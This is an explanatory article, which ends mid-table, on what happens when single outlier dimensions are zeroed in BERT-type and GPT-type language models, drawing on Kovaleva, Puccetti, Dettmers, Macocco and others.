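# Ablating single outlier dimensions in BERT and GPT language models

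## What is an outlier dimension, and what does ablating one mean?

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of a transformer's internal vectors that has far larger values than the other coordinates on most inputs. The transformer is the neural network design behind almost all current language models. Its internal vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and by most counts between one and a few dozen of them are outliers.

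Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) ran an early and much-cited test of removing outlier dimensions in *BERT Busters*. They set two of the 768 coordinates in the language model BERT to zero and its predictions became much worse, whereas zeroing two random coordinates changed almost nothing. This kind of experiment is called an ablation. Researchers remove or overwrite one part of a network, leave the rest alone, and measure how much worse the network performs.

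### The hidden state and how a model scores

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two BERT models that Google released in 2018, the vector has 768 numbers, and twelve layers update it one after another. The vector that a token carries from layer to layer is its hidden state (often called the "residual stream" in work on GPT-type models). A dimension is one fixed position in that vector, so dimension 308 of BERT-base is the number at index 308, counting from zero, in every token's hidden state. The index itself has no meaning, and Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that two public copies of BERT-base, one from Google and one from the model library Hugging Face, have their outliers at different indices.

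Each layer contains two sublayers, which Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe in full in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. The self-attention sublayer moves information between tokens. Three matrices turn each hidden state into a query, a key and a value. The model scores a token's query against the keys of the tokens available to it, a softmax function converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and the token receives the weighted sum of those tokens' values. The feed-forward sublayer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A residual connection adds each sublayer's output to its input, so the sublayer updates the hidden state rather than replacing it.

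After the last layer, GPT-type models multiply the hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. BERT applies an extra transformation first but produces the same kind of scores.

BERT is trained with masked language modelling, in which about 15% of the tokens are hidden and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. GPT-type models are trained with autoregressive language modelling, in which the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, also call this causal or left-to-right language modelling.

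Cross-entropy loss and perplexity can measure both masked and autoregressive prediction. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower is better for both. Kovaleva and colleagues measured a loss of 2.30 for the intact BERT-base on WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. That corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Adding 1 to the loss multiplies the perplexity by about 2.7, so the same damage looks much larger when reported as perplexity. Scores of masked and autoregressive models aren't directly comparable, because a masked model uses the words after the missing token as well as those before it.

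### LayerNorm, and where it sits

Adding up the outputs of many sublayers could let the hidden state grow or drift, and transformers keep its scale in check with layer normalization, or LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, it computes the mean and variance over the coordinates,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}(x_k-\mu)^2,$$

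and then outputs, for each coordinate $j$,

$$y_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_j .$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The model learns one gain $\gamma_j$ and one bias $\beta_j$ per dimension during training, and these are the same for every token and every text. The mean and variance are computed from each hidden state and applied to all $d$ of its coordinates, so one very large coordinate affects the scaling of all the rest. Many newer models use RMSNorm, from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which divides by the root mean square $\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2+\epsilon}$ without subtracting the mean.

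Where the normalization sits turns out to matter a good deal for ablation. BERT follows the original post-LN order. With $x$ for the hidden state that enters a layer and $x'$ for the one that leaves it:

$$h = \mathrm{LN}(x + \mathrm{Attention}(x)), \qquad x' = \mathrm{LN}(h + \mathrm{FFN}(h)).$$

Attention processes the hidden state, the layer adds the result back to the hidden state, and a first LayerNorm normalizes the sum. The feed-forward network (FFN) then processes that normalized vector, the layer adds the result back to the vector, and a second LayerNorm, the output LayerNorm, normalizes the new sum. The output LayerNorm applies its gains and biases to the whole vector just before it passes to the next layer.

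GPT-2 uses the pre-LN order:

$$h = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x' = h + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(h)).$$

In a pre-LN model, each sublayer takes a normalized copy of the hidden state as input and adds its output directly to the hidden state, which no LayerNorm rescales between layers. A final LayerNorm follows the last layer, just before the unembedding matrix. Each coordinate of the hidden state before that final LayerNorm is therefore the sum of the initial embedding's value at that coordinate and everything the sublayers have added to it.

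### Four definitions

There is no agreed threshold for calling a dimension an outlier. The most important definitions for the ablation results come from Kovaleva and colleagues and three other studies: *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022), *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), and *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025).

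| Study | What it looks at | Threshold | How widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Gain and bias of the output LayerNorm | Both at least 3 standard deviations from the layer's mean (2 for RoBERTa) | At least half the layers (a third for BERT-large) |
| Puccetti and colleagues | The same parameters, plus accuracy after ablation | Unusual magnitude, and at least 5 times more damage on a language task | Consistently across layers |
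| Dettmers and colleagues | Values in the hidden state | Magnitude of at least 6 | At least 25% of layers and 6% of sequence positions |
| Macocco and colleagues | Values in the last layer | Median value among the top 1% of all absolute values in that layer | At least half of the inputs |

*BERT Busters* identifies outlier dimensions from the gains and biases stored in the model, without running any text. In BERT-base it selects dimensions 308 and 381. According to the per-layer figures in the paper's appendix, 308 meets the definition in eight of the twelve layers and 381 in seven. "Far from the mean" includes far below it. The gain of dimension 381 is below average in every layer; in layer 11 it is 0.185, against an average of 0.817. Its bias in that layer is 1.234, the largest of all 768, when the average is about -0.04. The small gain shrinks the part of the value that varies with the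 text, and the large bias adds the same amount for every token. The effect is visible in the values, as Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally high magnitudes at the outlier positions for up to 95% of the WikiText tokens.

The relaxed thresholds for BERT-large and for RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, are a weakness of the original definition. They were loosened where the strict version did not fit, and Puccetti and colleagues remark that the definition is not entirely formal. They added a requirement that zeroing a dimension must reduce accuracy at least five times more (presumably compared with an ordinary dimension) on MNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They did this because some dimensions with unusual parameters turn out to be nearly harmless to remove. But excluding those dimensions makes outlier dimensions matter by definition, which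 is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know whether they matter.

Dettmers and colleagues wanted to store and multiply most of a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, but large values make that scheme less precise. They set the threshold at 6 because keeping every dimension with a value that large in 16 bits stopped their compressed models from losing quality. They then set the requirements on layers and positions so that their smallest model would have a single outlier. The other dimensions in their models usually stay between -3.5 and 3.5. Which dimensions pass an absolute cutoff like this depends on the scale of a given model's values, and the requirement of 6% of positions is far below "most inputs".

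Macocco and colleagues use a ranking instead, so their criterion carries over between models regardless of scale. They fed 50,000 WikiText passages to eight models and looked only at the last layer, where they found between 4 (OPT-13b) and 38 (Qwen-14b) outlier dimensions out of several thousand. Most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, whereas the two BERT papers require consistency across layers. A last-layer outlier in a modern model may therefore have little in common with dimension 308 in BERT.

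### Massive activations are something else

Some extreme values appear only at particular tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a single value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four massive activations among roughly 40,000 values at a given layer, all in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. An outlier dimension differs in that it has large values at nearly every token.

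Using a version of the definition from *LLM.int8()*, Sun and colleagues also found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which hosts massive activations. In some newer models, the same dimension can show both patterns. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that in Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large model from Alibaba, dimensions 1806 and 1423 exceed 1,000 at the first token, and dimension 1423 is also persistently large at most other tokens. According to the same study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS has outlier dimensions but no massive activations on real tokens.

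Papers use inconsistent terms for outlier dimensions and massive activations. Qiu and colleagues call outlier dimensions "residual sinks". In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) call them "channel-wise outliers" and call massive activations "massive spikes", and they include an appendix reconciling the conflicting terms of earlier papers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) treats work on both as one line of research and credits Dettmers and colleagues with first identifying massive activations in large language models, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of overlap that Sun and colleagues found. The distinction matters for ablation because zeroing an outlier dimension changes the hidden state of every token, whereas zeroing a massive activation changes one or two numbers at one or two tokens, so a result about one is not evidence about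 the other.

### How to set a dimension to zero

Zero ablation sets a component's value to zero while the model runs. One can overwrite the number directly, or zero the parameters that produce it. In a post-LN model the second way is simple, because the output LayerNorm computes coordinate $j$ as $\gamma_j \hat{x}_j + \beta_j$, where $\hat{x}_j$ is the normalized input. With both parameters at zero,

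$$y_j = 0\cdot\hat{x}_j + 0 = 0$$

for every token of every text. Both have to go. Zeroing only the gain would leave the constant $\beta_j$ in place, and zeroing only the bias would leave the part that varies with the input. As Puccetti and colleagues note, zeroing the pair is equivalent to zeroing that coordinate of the hidden state the layer puts out.

Each of BERT-base's twelve layers has an output LayerNorm with one gain and one bias per dimension, so ablating one dimension throughout the model means zeroing 24 parameters. Ablating both dimensions 308 and 381 means zeroing 48 of the model's about 110 million parameters.

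The coordinate is zero at the end of each layer but becomes nonzero again halfway through the next. The procedure does not change the parameters of the first LayerNorm in each layer, the one after attention, and that LayerNorm's bias is also unusually large at the outlier positions.

In a pre-LN model, the same edit would zero the coordinate only in the copy that a sublayer reads, and the hidden state itself would keep the value. Researchers have therefore ablated outlier dimensions in other places. For GPT-2, Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the feed-forward weights and biases that write to the coordinate, which leaves the contributions from attention and the embedding in place. Dettmers and colleagues zeroed outlier coordinates just before the matrices that compute queries, keys and values. Macocco and colleagues zeroed them in the last layer, where the change cannot affect later layers.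 These edits are all called ablating outlier dimensions, but there is no reason to expect them to do the same amount of damage.

Ablation can also replace the coordinate with a value other than zero. Mean ablation uses the coordinate's average over a reference dataset, and resample ablation uses its value on some other text.

Any edit to a trained network might hurt its performance, so a drop after ablation means little without a comparison, whichever method is used. The usual comparison is a random-dimension control, which applies the same edit to the same number of non-outlier dimensions. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed several dimensions at once, they averaged the control over 1,000 random draws. The control rules out the possibility that removing any two of BERT's 768 dimensions would cause a similar drop.

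With that explanation ruled out, researchers have inferred that a part of the model must do something important if removing it ruins the model and removing other parts of the same size does not. Kovaleva and colleagues write of a "crucial role" in language modelling, and Qiu and colleagues take the harm from clipping outliers as a sign that they have an essential function. The experiments measure how much worse the model gets, but it takes a further inference to conclude that the dimension had a function and that the damage shows what it was.

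## What happens to BERT-type models when one or two dimensions are zeroed?

Kovaleva and colleagues tested each of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, including the two that met their definition of an outlier. For each test, they zeroed one dimension in all twelve layers and measured the loss on the WikiText validation set, using passages of at most 256 tokens with 15% of the tokens masked. They ran the same tests on five other models of the BERT family.

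Zeroing a single dimension barely changed the loss in almost every case. In BERT-base, the loss averaged 2.31 when a non-outlier was zeroed, against 2.30 for the intact model, but zeroing dimension 308 raised it to 3.33. The other models' losses were also nearly flat across dimensions, with a few spikes at the outlier positions. Testing every dimension ensures that none that is harmful on its own is left out, as could happen with a random sample, but it could still miss dimensions that do harm only in combination. Kovaleva and colleagues therefore also zeroed all of a model's outliers at once and compared the results with those from zeroing random dimensions.

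The table gives the losses, with the perplexity in brackets. mBERT is the multilingual version of BERT.

| Model | Layers | Outliers | Intact | Worst single outlier zeroed | All outliers zeroed | Same number of random dimensions zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 4 | 2 | 2.26 (9.6) | 2.44 (11) | 2.93 (19) | 2.28 (9.8) |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 2 | 2.00 (7.4) | 2.87 (18) | 3.21 (25) | 2.04 (7.7) |
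| BERT-base | 12 | 2 | 2.30 (10) | 3.33 (28) | 4.53 (93) | 2.31 (10) |
| BERT-large | 24 | 3 | 2.28 (9.8) | 3.22 (25) | 5.49 (242) | 2.29 (9.9) |
| mBERT | 12 | 3 | 1.93 (6.9) | 3.21 (25) | 6.92 (1,012) | 1.96 (7.1) |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 2 | 1.99 (7.3) | 5.23 (187) | 7.85 (2,566) | 2.00 (7.4) |

RoBERTa degrades the most. When both outlier dimensions are zeroed, its uncertainty about a missing token rises from the equivalent of choosing among about 7 equally likely options to choosing among about 2,600. This is still better than uniform guessing over its vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.8, but a model that used only the overall frequency of each token would probably do about as well as the damaged RoBERTa.

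In Kovaleva and colleagues' table, removing one dimension (24 parameters) from RoBERTa raises the loss to 5.23, which is 2.6 times the intact loss. In one sentence of their text, they overstate this increase as almost a factor of 4, which matches the loss of 7.85 after removing two dimensions (48 parameters). The error probably arose when they switched from reporting perplexity to reporting loss. In an earlier version of the paper, they gave the increase in perplexity as "more than a factor of 20", which is correct for a single dimension (7.3 to 187.4).

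In RoBERTa's controls, zeroing one non-outlier dimension gives an average loss of 2.03, slightly more than the 2.00 for two random ones, although two should do at least as much damage as one. The paper doesn't explain this, but both losses are tiny compared with the outlier effect.

Zeroing both outlier dimensions in BERT-base raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. Zeroing 308 alone adds 1.02 to the loss and zeroing 381 alone adds 0.14. If these effects were additive, zeroing both would give a loss of 3.46, but the measured loss is 4.53. Perhaps each dimension partly compensates for the absence of the other, or perhaps removing one makes the model more sensitive to removing the other. The losses alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

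In the first four rows, the loss increase from zeroing all outliers grows with model size, from 0.67 in BERT-small to 3.21 in BERT-large. Size isn't the only difference between these rows, because the edit applies to every layer, so deeper models are edited more times, and BERT-large also has a third dimension zeroed. Depth and width don't fully explain the damage, since RoBERTa matches BERT-base in both and has the same number of dimensions zeroed, yet its loss rises by 5.86 instead of 2.23.

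*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) independently identified RoBERTa's outliers by averaging about 3.6 million token vectors from film reviews and Quora questions, without looking at LayerNorm parameters. The dimensions that stood out were 588 and 77, the same two that Puccetti and colleagues later zeroed.

*An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) reports no major outliers in mBERT's hidden states, based on the average of 10,000 randomly chosen token representations. Yet zeroing three dimensions with unusual LayerNorm parameters pushed mBERT's perplexity above 1,000. These findings may both be right, because a dimension can count as an outlier by its LayerNorm parameters if its gain is unusually small, and its values then need not be large on average. If this explains the results, the size of a dimension's values doesn't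 reliably predict how much damage zeroing it will do.

### What the damaged models write

Kovaleva and colleagues illustrate the RoBERTa result with a short passage about the film *Ghostbusters* in which they masked six words. The intact model recovers four of them ("released", "acclaim", "received" and "action") and predicts plausible replacements for the other two, 1986 for 1984 and "often" for "repeatedly". With two random dimensions zeroed, its predictions are the same except that it predicts "particularly" instead of "often".

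With the two outliers zeroed, the model gets all six guesses wrong. It puts "never" where "released" should be, an end-of-text marker in place of the year, and "dinner" in a list that should have read "comedy, action, and horror". One guess, "known" in "It was well known for", is reasonable English.

The damage extends to words that were never masked. A masked language model makes a prediction at every position, and an intact model normally reproduces the visible words. The ablated RoBERTa turns the visible word "Ghostbusters" into "{ lock" and "blend" into "acker". In another sample, about the Beatles, "singles" becomes "Hearts" and "sold" becomes "Died". So the ablation weakens the model's ability to infer missing words from context and also disrupts how a token's identity gets from the input to the output.

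BERT-base's perplexity rises much less, and its errors in the same kind of test are also milder. It keeps most of the unmasked words, though it changes "river" to "child" in one sentence. Some of its guesses for masked words are still sensible ("would" for "could"), while others are fragments such as "yu" and "ness". This handful of samples shows the kind of errors the model makes better than how often it makes them.

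### Accuracy after fine-tuning

People usually fine-tune BERT rather than use it to fill in blanks. They add a small classifier that takes the final vector of a marker token at the start of the input, then train the whole model briefly on labelled examples. GLUE is a standard collection of English tasks for testing models fine-tuned this way. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on each task for four epochs (passes through the training data), always from the same initialization, and then zeroed dimensions with no further training. Zeroing dimensions before fine-tuning has a much milder effect.

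The next table shows the scores before zeroing and the changes in points after it. The CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the rest can be read as percentages of correct answers.

| Task | What the model judges | Intact | 308 zeroed | 381 zeroed | Both zeroed | Random pair zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are in meaning | 88.8 | -23.4 | -4.4 | -44.1 | 0.0 |
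| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 56.8 | -2.2 | -22.2 | -32.3 | -0.5 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 84.1 | -2.2 | -13.7 | -27.9 | +0.3 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 92.5 | -0.6 | -3.4 | -20.8 | +0.1 |
| QQP | Whether two Quora questions ask the same thing | 89.8 | -1.0 | -10.8 | -13.0 | +0.1 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 90.6 | -1.9 | -7.3 | -12.2 | 0.0 |
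| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 61.7 | -7.2 | -5.0 | -10.0 | +0.5 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 87.2 | -10.5 | -4.6 | -8.6 | -1.1 |

Zeroing random pairs of dimensions is harmless, which fits with other evidence that BERT is highly redundant. Puccetti and colleagues note that 30 to 40% of such a model can be pruned without a significant drop in performance. In *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025), two or three well-chosen dimensions worked nearly as well as all of them on most of the tasks tested, with MNLI the exception. Given this redundancy, it is surprising that zeroing just 48 parameters lowers the MNLI score by 28 points.

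The drops are only roughly comparable across tasks, though, because the tasks use different metrics. Kovaleva and colleagues single out STS-B and CoLA as the worst affected and call both regression tasks, but CoLA is a yes-or-no task scored by a correlation. A correlation can fall to zero, whereas accuracy on a two-way task seldom falls far below 50%.

*Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) uses "outlier dimensions" differently, to mean the individual weights that change most in a restricted form of fine-tuning, out of about 7 million weights per layer. Zeroing the top one in each layer of BERT-base made almost no difference. Zeroing about 0.3% of the encoder's weights (roughly 255,000) reduced GLUE scores to about the floor for each task, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer: 0 on CoLA and STS-B, 34% on MNLI, 51% on SST-2, 53% on RTE, 63% on QQP and 68%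 on MRPC. Zeroing the same number of random weights left MNLI at 83.7%.

RTE is among the worst results in the table relative to these floors. Its 10-point drop leaves BERT at 51.7%, no better than a constant answer. The drop on SST-2 is twice as large, but the ablated model still scores 71.7% and clearly retains some ability to tell good reviews from bad ones. MNLI is in between, at 56%.

### The replication

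The GLUE results above come from one fine-tuning run per task, and BERT's scores vary between runs. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuned models for each task. Their averages and standard deviations are:

| Task | Intact | 308 zeroed | 381 zeroed | Both zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 89.0 ± 0.3 | 56.9 ± 17.4 | 78.1 ± 4.8 | 35.7 ± 15.3 |
| CoLA | 56.9 ± 1.5 | 47.3 ± 1.2 | 33.8 ± 9.4 | 15.9 ± 4.2 |
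| MNLI | 84.5 ± 0.2 | 81.4 ± 1.1 | 73.2 ± 2.1 | 58.4 ± 3.3 |
| SST-2 | 92.8 ± 0.5 | 90.8 ± 1.1 | 87.9 ± 1.0 | 76.0 ± 2.4 |
| QQP | 91.1 ± 0.1 | 89.1 ± 1.6 | 79.8 ± 3.2 | 74.6 ± 4.6 |
| QNLI | 91.4 ± 0.1 | 88.9 ± 0.8 | 80.3 ± 1.5 | 74.5 ± 1.3 |
| RTE | 66.3 ± 1.6 | 62.1 ± 3.2 | 55.8 ± 1.6 | 55.3 ± 4.5 |
| MRPC | 84.3 ± 1.1 | 54.0 ± 12.3 | 64.6 ± 15.2 | 55.1 ± 16.3 |

Zeroing the outlier dimensions lowered the MNLI score from 84.5 to 58.4 and the CoLA score from 56.9 to 15.9. Both drops are many times larger than the spread between runs. Zeroing two random dimensions never changed an average score by more than half a point.

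Scores vary much more among the ablated models than among the intact ones. Five models that score within a fraction of a point of each other on STS-B end up far apart once dimension 308 is zeroed, so the amount of damage depends on details of the fine-tuning that don't show up in the intact models' scores. On MRPC, the averages of 54 and 55 are below the 68% that a model would get by always answering "paraphrase". Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score 32%, and the large spread suggests that some ablated models favor one answer and some the other. That would also explain why, in both studies, removing both dimensions looks no worse on MRPC than removing 308 alone.

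These five runs all start from the same pretrained BERT-base, so the spread reflects differences in fine-tuning, not differences between pretrained models. Some evidence on the latter comes from Puccetti and colleagues, who also examined a BERT-base that Google researchers had trained from another random starting point. It had outliers at dimensions 218 and 674. They took checkpoints from throughout its pretraining and fine-tuned them on MNLI. From about step 80,000 onward, removing 218 clearly hurt accuracy, while removing 674 alone did not at first.

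The timing roughly agrees with an earlier observation by Kovaleva and colleagues, who trained a BERT-medium from scratch and saw gains and biases begin to spread out after around 50,000 steps, about when the training loss began to fall. Only one dimension in that model, 417, met their definition of an outlier, although the published BERT-medium has two. The effect therefore occurs in more than one set of weights, but the number and strength of the outliers vary between training runs.

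RoBERTa's scores on the GLUE tasks also drop much more than BERT-base's. Puccetti and colleagues found that zeroing dimension 588 alone cut RoBERTa's MNLI score from 87.6 to 59.4 and its CoLA score from 58.3 to 7.4. Zeroing dimension 77 alone lowered MNLI by only about 2 points and CoLA by about 7. Zeroing both reduced MNLI to 44.9 and left QNLI, QQP and RTE at about the scores a model would get by always giving the same answer.

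### Which dimension matters more?

On WikiText, removing dimension 308 from BERT-base adds about seven times as much masked-word prediction loss as removing 381, the model's other outlier dimension. That result alone might suggest that 381 matters little.

On MNLI the order is reversed. In the original experiment, removing 381 lowered the score by 13.7 points and removing 308 lowered it by 2.2. In the replication, the drops were 11.3 and 3.1 points. Removing 381 also does more harm on CoLA, SST-2, QQP and QNLI in both studies. Removing 308 does more harm on STS-B, by a wide margin on average in both studies, and probably on MRPC, though the replication results for MRPC are too noisy to be conclusive. On RTE, the two studies differ on which removal does more harm.

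Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because fine-tuning cancels part of the effect of zeroing 308. In masked-word prediction, zeroing 308 does most of its damage in the last layers, which are also the layers that fine-tuning changes most. This explanation may be right, but 308 was intact during fine-tuning, so the training did not reward the model for working without it. Any reduced dependence on 308 would have to be a side effect of learning the task.

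Another possible reason is that the two tests use different parts of the output. Masked-word prediction uses the final hidden states at the masked positions to pick one word from a vocabulary of about 30,000. A GLUE classifier uses the vector of a single marker token to choose among two or three labels. Damage that makes individual words hard to identify might leave the marker token's vector fairly usable, and the reverse could also happen.

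There is no single answer to how important dimension 308 is in BERT-base. The results for RoBERTa are more consistent, at least in fine-tuned models, where zeroing dimension 588 does more damage than zeroing the other outlier dimension on all eight tasks.

### Large parameters elsewhere in the model

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested whether an outlier's consistent position across layers matters, or whether removing any equally large parameters would be just as harmful. They ranked the 9,216 gains in BERT-base's output LayerNorms by size, regardless of position, and zeroed the largest 24 along with their paired biases. In a separate test, they zeroed the 24 largest biases and their paired gains. Each edit changes 48 parameters, the same number as zeroing dimensions 308 and 381 in every layer.

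Removing the largest gains gave a loss of 2.74 (a perplexity of about 15), removing the largest biases gave 3.42 (about 31), and removing the two outlier dimensions gave 4.53 (about 93). Removing 24 random pairs of parameters left perplexity at about 10. Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that the parameters' size and consistent position are both responsible for the damage.

The case is weaker when the edits are half as large. Zeroing the 12 largest biases and their gains gave a loss of 3.21. This is close to the 3.32 from removing dimension 308 in all 12 layers, and well above the 2.44 from removing dimension 381. So zeroing parameters chosen only for their size can raise the loss more than removing a real outlier dimension.

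A bigger problem is that the ranked lists almost certainly contain parts of 308 and 381. According to the paper's appendix, one or the other has the largest bias in eight of the twelve layers. Dimension 308 also has the largest gain in layers 8 to 11, with values from 1.16 to 1.67 where the average is about 0.8. Removing "the largest parameters anywhere" is therefore partly an outlier ablation in a few layers. (Zeroing both outliers in just the last four layers gives a loss of 2.81, not far from the result for the largest gains.)

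Because so many of the largest parameters are at the outlier positions, large parameters elsewhere may matter even less than the figures suggest, which would make 308 and 381 look more special. This overlap also means the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of position. Taking 308 and 381 off the lists before ranking would have made for a much better test.

### Other transformers

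Kovaleva and colleagues ran the sweep on three other models that normalize at the end of each layer, then zeroed the two most damaging dimensions together. The loss rose from 4.8 to 8.1 in the generator of ELECTRA, a BERT-like model that fills in masked words, and from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet, which predicts the tokens of a text in a shuffled order. In BART, which has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output, they zeroed dimensions only in the encoder. Its loss on summarizing news articles rose from 3.1 to 4.4.

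For these models, the researchers chose dimensions by how much damage zeroing them caused, instead of predicting the damage from the parameters. The results show that a few dimensions matter far more than the rest, but not whether unusual LayerNorm parameters identify those dimensions, as they do in BERT. Removing one dimension did much less damage to GPT-2, which normalizes in a different place.

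The effect also appears, weakly, in a vision transformer, which processes image patches instead of tokens. Puccetti and colleagues found two candidate outlier dimensions in one such model, 187 and 759. On CIFAR-100, an image classification task with 100 categories, removing both lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9%, while removing two random dimensions lowered it by 0.1 points. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, removing the two candidates lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 98.5%.

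They suggest that ten categories are easy to tell apart even in a damaged representation. The model's design may also contribute. Vision transformers of this type use the pre-LN order, so zeroing LayerNorm parameters doesn't remove the dimension from the hidden state itself. This means the vision result isn't directly comparable with BERT's. Puccetti and colleagues also looked for outliers in a protein model and an audio model and found none.

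## Do GPT-type models collapse in the same way?

Only some GPT-type models collapse. In the published ablations, the damage ranges from a loss of 0.2 percentage points of accuracy to complete failure. The studies zeroed between one and 38 dimensions, and did so in different places, so some of the variation probably comes from the experiments rather than the models.

### GPT-2: one dimension, then six

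Kovaleva and colleagues tested GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, 1,280 dimensions and about 770 million parameters. The loss on WikiText rose from 3.0 to 3.2 when they disabled one of the dimensions whose removal did the most damage. Perplexity rose from about 20 to about 25, a mild effect compared with BERT-base, where zeroing dimension 308 alone nearly tripled perplexity.

Disabling six dimensions at once raised perplexity more than 300-fold. Starting from 20, that means a perplexity of at least 6,000, or a loss of about 8.7. Disabling only two dimensions raised RoBERTa's perplexity by a similar factor.

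Disabling six dimensions together added about 5.7 to the loss, which is strange because no single dimension adds much more than 0.2, and six such effects would sum to only a little over 1. BERT-base's two outliers also did more damage together than separately, though the gap was far smaller. A search that disables one dimension at a time works well for BERT but would have missed nearly all of the damage from these six dimensions. The paper reports the six-dimension result in one sentence and doesn't identify the dimensions or give a control with six random ones.

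The GPT ablation was also incomplete. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the row of each layer's feed-forward output matrix that writes to the dimension, along with the corresponding bias, but the embedding and the attention sublayers could still write to it. The BERT edit left none of these contributions in a layer's output.

Disabling one dimension in 36 layers of GPT-2 changes about 184,000 parameters, compared with 24 in BERT-base, because each GPT-2 row has 5,120 weights and one bias. The number of parameters changed is a poor measure of how thorough an ablation is.

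Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 large was less affected because it is bigger than the other models they tested. That's possible, but among the BERT models they tested, the larger ones were generally affected more. The incomplete removal of the coordinate seems at least as good an explanation. Testing a small GPT-2 in the same way, or removing the coordinate completely from the large one, would have helped decide between these explanations. In a different GPT-2 experiment, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that removing the most extreme dimensions changed the model's predictions very little.

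### Up to seven dimensions at the input to attention

In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues reported much heavier damage in larger models. They studied ten GPT-type models with up to 13 billion parameters: four versions of GPT-2, five models from Meta, and EleutherAI's GPT-J. No model had more than seven outlier dimensions, which they defined by magnitudes of at least 6. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 of these large values across all layers, all in the same six dimensions.

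Zeroing all of a model's outlier dimensions just before the matrices that compute queries, keys and values increased perplexity by 600 to 1,000%. Zeroing seven random dimensions in the same place increased it by about 0.1%.

An increase of 600 to 1,000% makes perplexity 7 to 11 times as large, which adds between 1.9 and 2.4 to the loss. This is about the same damage as in BERT-base, where zeroing two dimensions added 2.2, but it took up to seven dimensions. Dettmers and colleagues don't give a figure for each model, and they didn't remove the dimensions one at a time.

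They also recorded the largest attention weight each head assigned for each token. Zeroing the outliers lowered it from about 40% to about 20% on average. Removing random dimensions lowered it by no more than 0.3%.

For this measurement they treated each layer separately. They computed the attention weights with the outliers zeroed, recorded the result, and then passed the normal weights on, so that the next layer received undamaged input. The drop in a given layer therefore can't come from errors accumulated in earlier layers, and shows that the layer's attention weights depend directly on the outlier values in its input. Flatter attention isn't necessarily worse, though, and only the perplexity test, where errors did accumulate, shows harm to prediction.

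If the researchers zeroed the outliers only in the normalized copy that enters attention, as their description suggests, the feed-forward sublayers still received the large values. The GPT-2 large experiment did nearly the opposite. It stopped the feed-forward sublayers from writing to a dimension, but attention could still read whatever was there. Neither experiment shows what happens when the dimension is removed entirely.

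### Last-layer outliers in eight models

Macocco and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models come from companies including Meta, Google and Alibaba, and from two non-profits, EleutherAI (Pythia) and the Allen Institute for AI (OLMo). The researchers gave each model the first 100 words of 50,000 WikiText passages and counted how often its top prediction for the next token was right. They then set all of the model's last-layer outlier dimensions to zero together and repeated the count.

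The next table gives accuracies as percentages. Its final column gives the number of different tokens the model predicted, before and after zeroing.

| Model | Outliers zeroed | Intact accuracy | Accuracy after zeroing | Change in points | Different tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-12b | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | -19.2 | 8,029 → 1,821 |
| Qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | -17.7 | 8,171 → 11,233 |
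| OLMo2-13b | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | -11.1 | 8,317 → 13,320 |
| Pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | -8.7 | 7,504 → 11,116 |
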